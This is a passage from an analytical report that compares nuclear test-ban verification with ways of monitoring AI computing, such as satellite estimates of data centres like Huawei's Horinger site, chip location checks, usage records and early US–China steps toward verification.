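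The unfinished operational manual is a more political problem. It has to turn the compromises of 1996 into instructions that a team leader can follow. For example, the host has the final decision on access, so the manual has to explain what the team should do when the host refuses access and offers an alternative. The wording could matter a great deal to a government with secrets near its test site, and governments are under little pressure to agree on it while inspections are impossible.

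Exercises can show whether a draft is workable, but even a finished draft would have no legal authority until the treaty enters into force and the first conference of its members approves it.

### Hosting an exercise and accepting an inspection

Governments have been quite willing to take part in these exercises. Russia sent experts to Namibia three years after withdrawing its ratification of the treaty. Hungary hosted preparatory exercises in 2013 and 2024. The second covered 382 square kilometres of moderately mountainous country, according to Scoop, a New Zealand news site. Croatia, Ukraine, Austria and South Korea have hosted other preparatory exercises.

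Host countries also benefit from the exercises. Xinhua reported that Namibia's foreign minister, Selma Ashipala-Musavyi, presented the exercise there as proof of the country's commitment to disarmament. The exercise also fits Namibia's plans for its own nuclear industry, since the country exports uranium and wants to generate nuclear power. The Villager, a Namibian newspaper, describes it as part of an effort to play a larger role in nuclear science.

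None of the exercises on the CTBTO's list took place in the nine states whose ratification the treaty still needs to enter into force. Semipalatinsk had been a real test site, but it served the Soviet weapons programme, and Kazakhstan had no such programme to protect. In Jordan and Namibia, the inspectors could find only what the organisers had put there.

Hosting an exercise is weak evidence of how a government would respond to an accusation. The host agrees in advance to the dates, area and equipment, and it can change its mind, as Sri Lanka did. An inspection under the treaty would take place because another government suspected the host and at least 30 Council members approved it, and the host could not simply cancel it.

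Sending experts requires even less of a government, because they work in another country. Russia's participation in Namibia revealed nothing about Novaya Zemlya, its own test site. The Russian experts may also have learned how inspectors choose where to look, which would be useful to a state that wanted to conduct an inspection, prepare for one or hide something from one.

The exercises weaken the simplest version of the argument about intrusiveness. Governments welcome foreigners with radiation detectors at harmless sites, yet some of the same governments withhold readings from an air filter when those readings might expose a secret. Governments seem to care more about what a monitor might find and who chooses where it looks than about whether the monitor is a person or a machine.

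### Visits by invitation

A government could invite foreign experts to its actual test site now, without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. Such a visit would fall between an exercise and an inspection, and would not require the treaty's Executive Council or an operational manual. It could help clear up a suspicion through consultation, which a 2024 Open Nuclear Network report found to be the neglected part of the verification system.

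The United States has already invited foreign officials and civilian experts to the Nevada facilities that support its subcritical experiments, according to the Hoover Institution, an American research organisation. Inviting rivals has proved harder. In 2023, when officials suggested Russian and Chinese visits, Elise Stefanik and 18 other House Republicans demanded answers from the Biden administration. Townhall (2023), a conservative news site, quotes Stefanik as objecting to "unprecedented access and insight into our nuclear weapons".

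Doug Lamborn, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for nuclear forces, introduced an amendment to stop the visits. According to The New American, another conservative outlet, the Energy Department replied that it had made no invitations and was not discussing visits with either country. The reaction in Congress would have made any later offer politically harder for the administration.

Stefanik's concern about what visitors might learn had some basis. Chinese and American weapons scientists began to meet in the late 1970s, and the physicist Yang Fujia later arranged for staff from an American weapons laboratory and the Energy Department to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that the American visitors went to Lop Nor and gathered information on the geology and depth of the tunnels, which the United States could later use.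 Analysts need these details to convert the magnitude of a seismic signal into a yield. The visit made China's tests easier to monitor, but it also gave the United States a better idea of what China's weapons could do. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, which China accepted in this case.

China has recently been more open about places it no longer uses. In March 2026 it took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to the retired 816 nuclear plant in Chongqing. It has apparently been less willing to accept permanent sensors near Lop Nor. According to TribToday's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Christopher Yeaw, the American official who described the evidence for a Chinese test, said China had refused in talks to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nor as the United States allows them to its Nevada site. He may have been referring to the 1996 negotiations,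 when China objected to closer monitoring.

On 6 October 2026, CNN reported that the United States and China had been discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. The Trump administration was pushing for the visits, according to Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. But CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reports that China had raised the idea first, at meetings with American officials earlier in the year. The discussions covered American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. They also touched on test sites, according to 观察者网's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), a Chinese summary of the CNN report. The discussions were informal, took place mostly around meetings of the five recognised nuclear powers, and had produced no agreement.

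Three days later a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether it could confirm the report and whether China was willing to exchange visits. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, said only that the reports did not match the facts, according to 凤凰网's *中美是否将互访核设施？* (2026). Mao did not say whether China was willing, and may have meant either that there were no talks or only that CNN had described them wrongly.

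If CNN's sources are right, China was prepared to discuss American visitors at a test site despite its long resistance to inspections and nearby sensors. These positions may be consistent, because a short visit can be less intrusive than a nearby seismic station. Visitors see what the host has prepared for them on a day the host has chosen, while a station records everything around it continuously for years.

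The host's control over a visit also limits what the visit can prove. A host that had carried out a secret test could show visitors a different tunnel, and if it refused their request to see another, nobody would have to report the refusal.

Visits would be more useful before an accusation than after one. If experts measured the soil gases at Lop Nor or Nevada now and mapped the existing tunnels and rock piles, later inspectors could tell old traces from new ones. Jill Hruby proposed in 2023 that visits be repeated during subcritical experiments, which could also reassure rivals about the work that most often arouses suspicion. But the host government would have to keep issuing invitations, and it could stop when others most wanted to look.

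## What remote monitoring of AI computing can and cannot detect

No agreement limits AI computing yet, but outsiders already monitor some of it without permission. A large AI data centre is hard to hide because its chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the machines that remove the heat usually stand on the roof or beside the building. Observers can count these machines in satellite images and estimate how much computing the site could do. It is much harder to find out what the chips are computing and for whom.

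### What satellites showed at Horinger

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the data centre's capacity from satellite images and public documents.

The images show three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Buildings in the North zone have few cooling towers. Cottier and Bye concluded that these buildings probably do not hold powerful AI chips, because AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average and therefore need more cooling. They counted only four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment, two in the South zone and two in the West.

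To convert cooling into computing power, Epoch AI built a model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The size of a unit and the number and diameter of its fans indicate how much heat it can remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* then uses this formula:

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment uses. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The result for the four buildings at Horinger was 286 megawatts.

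Cooling equipment shows what a building could support, but not whether the building is operating. To judge that, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses water vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked outside and coloured "ghosts" around the fans. The ghosts appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving fan leaves a blurred trace. From these signs, the paper dates the start of operations to June 2025 at the first building, May 2026 at the next and August 2026 at a third. The fourth had shown no sign of activity.

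Satellites cannot photograph chips inside a building, so Cottier and Bye inferred the number and type of chips at Horinger from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips enter use four months after sale. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Analysts often convert such totals into an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. The operating chips at Horinger were equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

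The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, but the estimate is still useful. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If their figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger would have only about 12 percent even at the top of the range. Satellites can therefore support a claim that one site is much larger than another, but they would be of little help in deciding whether a site had exceeded a legal limit by 10 percent.

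#### Where the estimates go wrong

Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where it had another figure for comparison, its model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. This is encouraging but not an independent test, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data.

Confusing one kind of cooling equipment with another can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated a power of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Some of Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

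Satellites track construction better than they track daily activity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a data centre belonging to the AI company xAI, which had permission for 15. Images could settle both cases because they involved large objects outdoors.

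The images also show things that a rule on AI might not need to check, such as a company's expansion plans and electricity supply. Photographs taken before the roof goes on may even show how the owner will arrange the server racks.

A government that wants to avoid attention could use smaller sites or put servers in existing buildings. Images are a poor way to find a data centre when nobody knows where to look. Epoch AI usually begins its search with news reports, company statements or planning documents. On 3 December 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (confidence interval 30 to 79 percent).

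#### Electricity and chip sales

Analysts can check the cooling estimate against power lines and substations. In Memphis, the local utility published that one new substation had a capacity of 150 megawatts. Analysts saw a second substation of about the same size and inferred that it could supply another 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's plans.

Grid readings would show how much power a site actually uses, but normally only the utility has them. The readings would also include cooling and other equipment, which typically bring a site's total to 1.3 times its IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A site could avoid the grid by generating its own electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that some naval reactors produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, while 100,000 H100s need about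 130 megawatts.

Sales figures help analysts identify the chips, but smuggling makes those figures less reliable. According to *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia chips worth an estimated $1 billion reportedly got past American export controls in the three months to July 2025. Investigators reconstructed the known cases months or years later from shipping and payment records.

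### From megawatts to a training run

A developer trains an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, over a vast number of calculations. The finished model then needs further calculations to answer each user. The Horinger figures show how far an outsider can get towards estimating either kind of work:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allow for empty racks | 286 MW × 76 percent | About 217 MW |
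| Leave out the building not yet operating | Epoch AI's building-by-building estimate | 170 MW |
| Convert power to chips | 170 MW / 1.5 kW per chip | About 113,000 chips |
| Find the maximum speed | 113,000 × 1.4×10¹⁵ operations a second | 1.6×10²⁰ a second |
| Allow for time lost to delays | Assume 40 percent of the maximum | 6.4×10¹⁹ a second |
| Run for 100 days | 6.4×10¹⁹ × 8.64 million seconds | 5.5×10²⁶ operations |

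The figure of 1.5 kilowatts per chip is Epoch AI's total for power divided by its total for chips, so it includes each chip's share of the other equipment. The 76 percent is the reported occupancy of racks in the wider Horinger area and may not be right for these buildings. The 40 percent is an assumption, because images taken from outside don't show how efficiently the chips work.

xAI trained its Grok 4 model with about 5×10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. On these assumptions, Horinger could match that in about 90 days. But if the true share of maximum speed lies between 20 and 50 percent, and the number of chips lies within Epoch AI's range, the 100-day total could be anywhere from 1.2×10²⁶ to 1.2×10²⁷ operations, a tenfold difference.

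The same total could come from serving users. As a rule of thumb, a model needs two operations per active parameter to produce one token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, 6.4×10¹⁹ operations a second would produce about 28 trillion tokens a day. The buildings, cooling towers and estimated number of operations would be the same for training and for serving. Horinger could also divide its chips between the two and change the division every day.

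A site's power supply is a poor guide to its computing capacity unless the type of chip is known. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska gets the equivalent of 199,000 H100s from 237 megawatts. That is about 840 per megawatt, compared with 480 at Horinger. An analyst who assumed that Horinger used chips as efficient as Google's would overestimate its computing capacity by three quarters.

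### Chips that prove where they are

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. The method needs the owner's cooperation, but nobody has to visit the data centre:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that identifies it.
2. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
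4. The landmark measures the delay and calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. Other landmarks repeat the test, and the chip must be somewhere within range of all of them.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, and the message has to go both ways, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. In practice the method locates a chip to within about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. That is often enough to identify the country, unless the chip is near a border.

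Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5–12.5 million a year. Developers have tested a simple version on H100s, and Nvidia is working on its own. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

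#### What else location reveals

To enforce a rule against moving chips to a certain country, a regulator needs to know only whether each chip is there. The checks would also reveal when a chip is connected and whether its replies suggest that someone has moved it. With a register of owners, the regulator could see how many chips each company runs in a region. IAPS suggests that regulators could use large clusters to roughly estimate the size of a model in training. A system that a country accepted to prevent smuggling might therefore help a rival estimate that country's computing capacity.

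Avellar and Grunewald rate the method "not invasive". That is true in that no inspector enters the building, but how much the method exposes depends on what the landmarks record and who can see those records. A system that reported only whether each chip had met the rule would expose much less.

Rajaraman and colleagues propose a chip that works only while it holds a short-lived permission, which it receives after each successful check. This makes evasion harder, but it also lets whoever runs the landmarks halt a data centre by stopping the checks. The test ban's sensors cannot stop the activity they monitor.

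#### How owners could evade the checks

An owner can always make a chip seem farther away than it is by delaying its replies. Making it seem nearer is harder, because no signal can travel faster than light. But ordinary internet traffic is slow and irregular, so a landmark has to accept some late replies from chips that haven't been moved. An owner who had moved a chip abroad could use a faster private line to keep its replies within that allowance. Each millisecond of allowance can hide about 100 kilometres of extra distance.

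Rajaraman and colleagues tried to reduce the allowance by putting a 5G radio in the same package as the chip. In their simulations, replies over an ordinary 5G connection varied by 39.28 milliseconds, enough to hide a distance of about 3,900 kilometres. A low-delay connection reduced the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, or about 260 kilometres. The simulated network had only one chip and no other traffic. Chips already in use do not have the radio.

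A thief who extracted a chip's secret key could leave the key in an approved country and use the chip elsewhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by small differences in their hardware instead of by a key. In small tests, they recognised up to 100 percent of the chips. An attacker could also take control of a landmark and falsify its measurements.

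The simplest way to evade remote checks is not to answer them. But a missing reply may have an ordinary cause. A chip cannot reply while it is in a crate or a warehouse, just as a monitoring station may stop transmitting because of a power cut. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. If an owner had diverted 10 percent of its chips, a random selection of 20 would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one diverted chip. The embassy would still have to check that each chip was the one requested and not a copy with the same serial number.

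### Records of what the chips did

A chip's location does not show how it is being used. A customer anywhere in the world can run computations on a chip in an approved country. Usage records could show what the chip was doing, and data centres already keep simple ones for maintenance.

Nvidia offers a service called Fleet Intelligence. A small program that the customer installs on its servers sends information about the chips to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia says the program tracks how busy the chips are, how much power they use, how they are set up and what errors occur. TechSpot reports that the dashboard also shows where the chips are. Nvidia publishes the program's source code, so customers can check what it collects. This gives them some of the "demonstrable control" that Vaynman thinks makes monitoring easier to accept.

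The service is voluntary and was not designed to catch cheats. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the operator controls the program and can switch it off or remove it. A record that a chip was 90 percent busy also would not show whether it was training a model.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe more demanding systems. The basic procedure would be:

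1. The developer declares which models, data and computer code it used.
2. The chips keep traces of their work, or separate devices copy the data passing between them.
3. A secure group of computers repeats part of the declared work and checks that the results match.
4. Power meters or other sensors show how much computing the site could have done, and monitors compare this with the declared total.

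The last step is meant to reveal work that the developer left out. At Horinger, a 5 percent gap over 100 days would be about 2.8×10²⁵ operations. Unexplained gaps of that size at 20 similar sites would add up to enough operations to train another Grok 4. The meters would have to be much more accurate than estimates based on satellite images.

These records could expose the most valuable things an AI company owns, including the model and its training data, as well as military work in the same building. Baker and colleagues would therefore analyse them confidentially and limit the system to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The monitors would receive only the result, but both sides would have to trust the equipment that produced it.

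A cheat might write code that looks innocent when a monitor reruns part of it, build a secret weakness into the hardware, or do the forbidden work on undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around both built-in and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a separate processor guarding the chip's connection to the outside is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure.

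Digital signatures would protect these records on their way to the monitors but, as with the test ban's data, could not prove that the sensor's readings were true. Somebody would have to install the external devices and make sure the host had not tampered with them, as with the "black boxes" of 1962.

### Why computing is harder to judge than an explosion

A nuclear explosion releases its energy almost at once, and if it is large enough, the resulting waves reach stations abroad whether or not the government consents. Computing sends no comparable signal across a border. Satellites can detect heat and buildings, but most information about the computing stays inside the data centre unless the owner shares it.

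Seismologists can also tell earthquakes from explosions because the two move the ground differently, and the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more unless the tester hides them. Training a model and serving users are harder to tell apart because both consist largely of the same kinds of arithmetic on the same chips. They have also become more alike, because developers now train models partly by having them produce large numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones. Detailed power readings might help, since demand from users rises and falls during the day, but an operator could fill the quiet hours with other work.

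Even a perfect remote measurement of AI computing would not show whether the work was allowed. The test ban forbids every nuclear explosion, so identifying one establishes a violation. But almost all AI computing is lawful, and an agreement would probably forbid only a small part of it. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari contrast a cluster of chips with sarin, a nerve gas with no civilian use. The same cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous.

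The usefulness of remote monitoring depends on the rule. It could help check a limit on the size of data centres or a ban on chips in a particular country, because both concern physical things. Checking a rule that developers must test dangerous models before releasing them would require evidence about the models, which satellite images could not provide.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues nonetheless propose a network modelled partly on the test ban's. It would collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with records that companies volunteer. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. The automatic trigger would also avoid the kind of vote that might have blocked an inspection at Lop Nor.

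The difficulty is deciding what counts as unusual. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger's capacity rose from the equivalent of 41,000 H100s in May 2026 to 81,000 in August, when another building opened. As far as anyone knows, this was ordinary commercial growth. A trigger sensitive enough to detect a secret project of that size would also lead to inspections of many lawful sites, and a less sensitive one would miss it.

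Evidence of a training run could also disappear quickly. Radioactive rock can prove decades later that someone tested a bomb, but a training run leaves a model and some records, which its owner can move or delete. The same chips can be serving customers the next day.

### Splitting the work and using less power

A developer may be able to divide a training run among several small sites, whereas a government cannot divide a nuclear explosion this way and get the same result. Ten sites would need only 17 megawatts each to match Horinger's present IT power. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images best suited to data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. A 2023 estimate found about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, so a monitor would have many sites to check even before looking for unreported ones.

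Connecting distant sites makes training more complicated and adds points of failure. In late 2025, Epoch AI thought companies would probably keep each large training run in one place for another two years, because single data centres were growing fast enough. It also noted that spreading the work lets a developer use spare electricity in several places. This forecast concerns what is convenient for companies, whereas a government trying to hide a project might accept slower or more expensive training.

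China switched on a computing network spanning 40 cities on 3 December 2025. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports a claim that the network achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre. If a leading model could be trained at close to that efficiency, monitors could not rely much on distance to stop developers from splitting training across sites. But the figure is a claim about a test network, repeated by a commercial vendor, and does not show that anyone has trained a leading model on it.

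A developer that spread Horinger's 113,000 chips across many sites would still have to buy all of them, and there are fewer advanced chip makers than possible server sites. Sales records and location checks would therefore become more useful as data centres became harder to spot. Fast links between the sites might also attract attention, though heavy data traffic, like heavy electricity use, is common in the computing industry.

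More efficient chips create a separate problem for monitoring based on power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, work that needs 100 megawatts today would need about 39 in two years. A limit set in megawatts would allow more computing every year unless governments kept lowering it.

The trend does not hold for every chip. Epoch AI expects another building at Horinger, still under construction in August 2026, to open in early 2028 with newer Ascend 950DT chips. Its projections imply that the building will add 135 megawatts but the equivalent of only 37,000 H100s, or about 270 per megawatt, well below the site's present 480. A monitor who applied the general trend to this building would greatly overestimate its computing capacity. Better training methods could instead lead a monitor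 to underestimate how capable a developer's models are, because a developer that needs fewer operations for the same result can build a more capable model without adding chips or cooling towers.

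## Whether states accept AI monitoring before a binding agreement

Nobody has yet offered governments a shared network for monitoring AI, so there is no record of which ones would join. The closest test is an American plan to track exported AI chips.

### Tracking exported chips

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would direct the US Commerce Department to require a way to check the location of exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed it and two other bills on chip exports, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval needed to attach the three bills to the annual defence bill, according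 to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but as of 4 December it had not yet released the text of this one. If the act becomes law, the Commerce Department will have 180 days to set the first requirements, according to Legis1, a website that follows Congress.

As drafted, the act would accept inspections of data centres, written statements from companies, or location signals from the chips themselves. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the signals as the toughest option. In the test-ban negotiations, governments usually found inspections harder to accept than sensors. The reverse may be true for chips, because a chip could report its position every time it came online, while an inspector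 might visit a data centre once a year.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could meet the requirements. Foster has an interest in making this claim, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. If his account is right, the industry was raising technical doubts as a bargaining position, much as some opponents of a test ban did around 1960.

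China objected early to chip tracking. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. In its notice, the regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It gave no technical evidence of a back door.

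Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", since hackers could use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). This objection did not rule out location checks, which do not require a secret way into the chip. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence. The company confirmed that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The software's published source code would not reassure a government that suspects a hidden function in the chip itself, because Nvidia cannot easily prove that there isn't one.

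On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the software. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records feed into Commerce Department audits. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) notes that Nvidia did not say when the rule would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips, slightly fewer than the estimated number of Huawei chips at Horinger alone.

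Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to testify to Congress about chips reaching China, and a stricter law looked likely. The announcement is therefore better evidence of what a company will do under pressure than of what it will do voluntarily.

### A one-sided test

China's objections are weak evidence about whether it would accept shared monitoring. Under the American plan, the location records would go to the United States and not to China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, praised the act for "denying our adversaries access to computing power", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*. Even a government that wanted a test ban would have good reason to reject a monitoring network that recorded explosions everywhere except Nevada and sent the data only to Washington.

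China's later complaints were also about more than tracking. In July 2026 its embassy in Washington condemned the three chip bills together as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of the bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The embassy's statement did not mention back doors. China also wants its companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and distrust of American chips encourages them to do so.

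The dispute is more informative about companies in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers smuggling more likely. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, complained that the rules risked "vilifying an entire region". But *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Rudometkin also said the company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia must reportedly join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners, according to *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware).

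These companies seem willing to accept monitoring in return for chips, but they have few other places to buy chips as good as Nvidia's. Their governments might judge the bargain differently if the records also covered military computing.

The Chinese regulator behind the 2025 summons was worried about remote shutdown as well as tracking. This suggests that, however little information it collected, a shared network that could switch off its members' data centres would be much harder to accept than one that only observed them.

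### What governments have accepted without a treaty

So far the United States and China have mainly agreed to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Like the test ban's consultation procedure, a channel of this kind lets a worried government ask questions but gives it no way to check the answers.

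In November President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details (Thorbecke 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained that promise. Neither commitment came with announced monitoring. The military one would be very hard to check, because an outsider would have to see inside a command system to know whether a person had really made the decision.

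Britain has proposed something slightly closer to monitoring. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The checks could amount to monitoring, depending on who does them and what the people doing them are allowed to see. Governments have yet to negotiate either point.

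The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts assess existing research and do no monitoring. The Group of Scientific Experts, by contrast, ran trials that showed what its system could and could not do.

National AI security institutes go furthest, because they examine the AI models themselves. Institutes from several countries have tested models together since 2024. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on the hacking abilities of two OpenAI models it had tested with their safeguards off. This is remarkable access for a foreign government without a treaty, but an American company gave it voluntarily to an ally, and China was not a founding member of the institutes' network. The tests also show only what a particular model can do, not how much computing went into it or whether the company has a stronger model it has not shared.

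None of these arrangements lets a government measure a rival's computing.

### Where verification could start

Some proposals would begin with a treaty and build the monitoring afterwards. The most detailed is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a 500th of what xAI used to train Grok 4. Members would have to report runs above 10²². Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, they would also have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to declared sites, where a new agency would monitor them. A council of 15 states could approve an inspection by a simple majority.

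The draft's commentary points out that AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, 13 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force. That treaty could therefore give verification to an existing organisation. If a single treaty has to both create an AI agency and ban the training, any delay in ratifying the ban will also delay the agency. According to the commentary, governments would probably avoid this problem in practice by splitting the draft into separate treaties.

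Nuclear history offers several ways to start early, and they need different amounts of prior agreement:

| Precedent | What governments had agreed when it began | What an AI version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976 | To study the problem together | Test monitoring methods and publish the results |
| IAEA, 1957 | A founding statute, but no general ban on acquiring nuclear weapons | Hire staff, set standards and monitor sites that members volunteer |
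| Preparatory Commission, 1996 | The full text of a treaty, not yet in force | Build and run the agreed network |

An AI preparatory commission in the strict sense is the most ambitious of these, because governments would first have to agree on what to ban and how to monitor it.

Some tools need even less agreement than an expert group. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools and discusses three in detail. The easiest to copy is a database of public information, such as company announcements, research papers and shipping records, because researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Epoch AI's list of data centres already provides part of such a database. Krawec rates voluntary reporting by AI developers as moderately feasible, since companies might disclose more to avoid stricter laws. Detailed inventories of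 the hardware in each data centre are the least feasible of the three, because they require a central body with the power to demand them.

Which states join an agreement also affects how it is monitored. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties did their own inspecting 95 percent of the time. In treaties with many members, an international organisation or other institution supplied the inspectors 47 percent of the time, and these institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected one another. A few organisations, notably the IAEA and the CTBTO, may account for much of this pattern. Still, it suggests that an agreement between only the United States and China would be more likely to rely on the two countries' own inspectors and satellites than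 on a shared network.

Washington and Beijing could immediately adopt one idea from bilateral treaties by promising not to hide cooling equipment and power lines from satellites. In the comparison, ten clauses forbid states from interfering with each other's national technical means and seven forbid concealment, and all 17 are in bilateral treaties. The promise would not require an agency, and it would protect a source of information that both governments already use.

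### Trials between rivals

Daley comes closest to proposing an AI version of the Group of Scientific Experts. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and allow it to be monitored. A jointly governed secretariat would compare records from the chips with inventories of who owns them, and request managed access if the two did not match. The agreement would limit surprise but not AI development, so each side could keep building larger models.

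This bargain would appeal only to governments that expect the race to continue without a decisive winner. If the leading country believes that a small advantage could become permanent, giving its rival early warning would mean giving up that advantage, however good the sensors are.

Daley wants government agencies, AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists to test the monitoring methods together before states negotiate such an agreement. The tests would measure what a system detects, how quickly it gives warning and what else it reveals. He calls the ability to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets "filterability". Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of such secrets in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods work against a government determined to learn more.

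In a simple trial, one country could run both declared and hidden jobs on a small cluster while the other country's analysts saw only the agreed measurements. The organisers would count the hidden jobs the analysts missed and the declared jobs they wrongly suspected, then ask the analysts what else they had learned about the cluster. Neither country would have to expose its best models.

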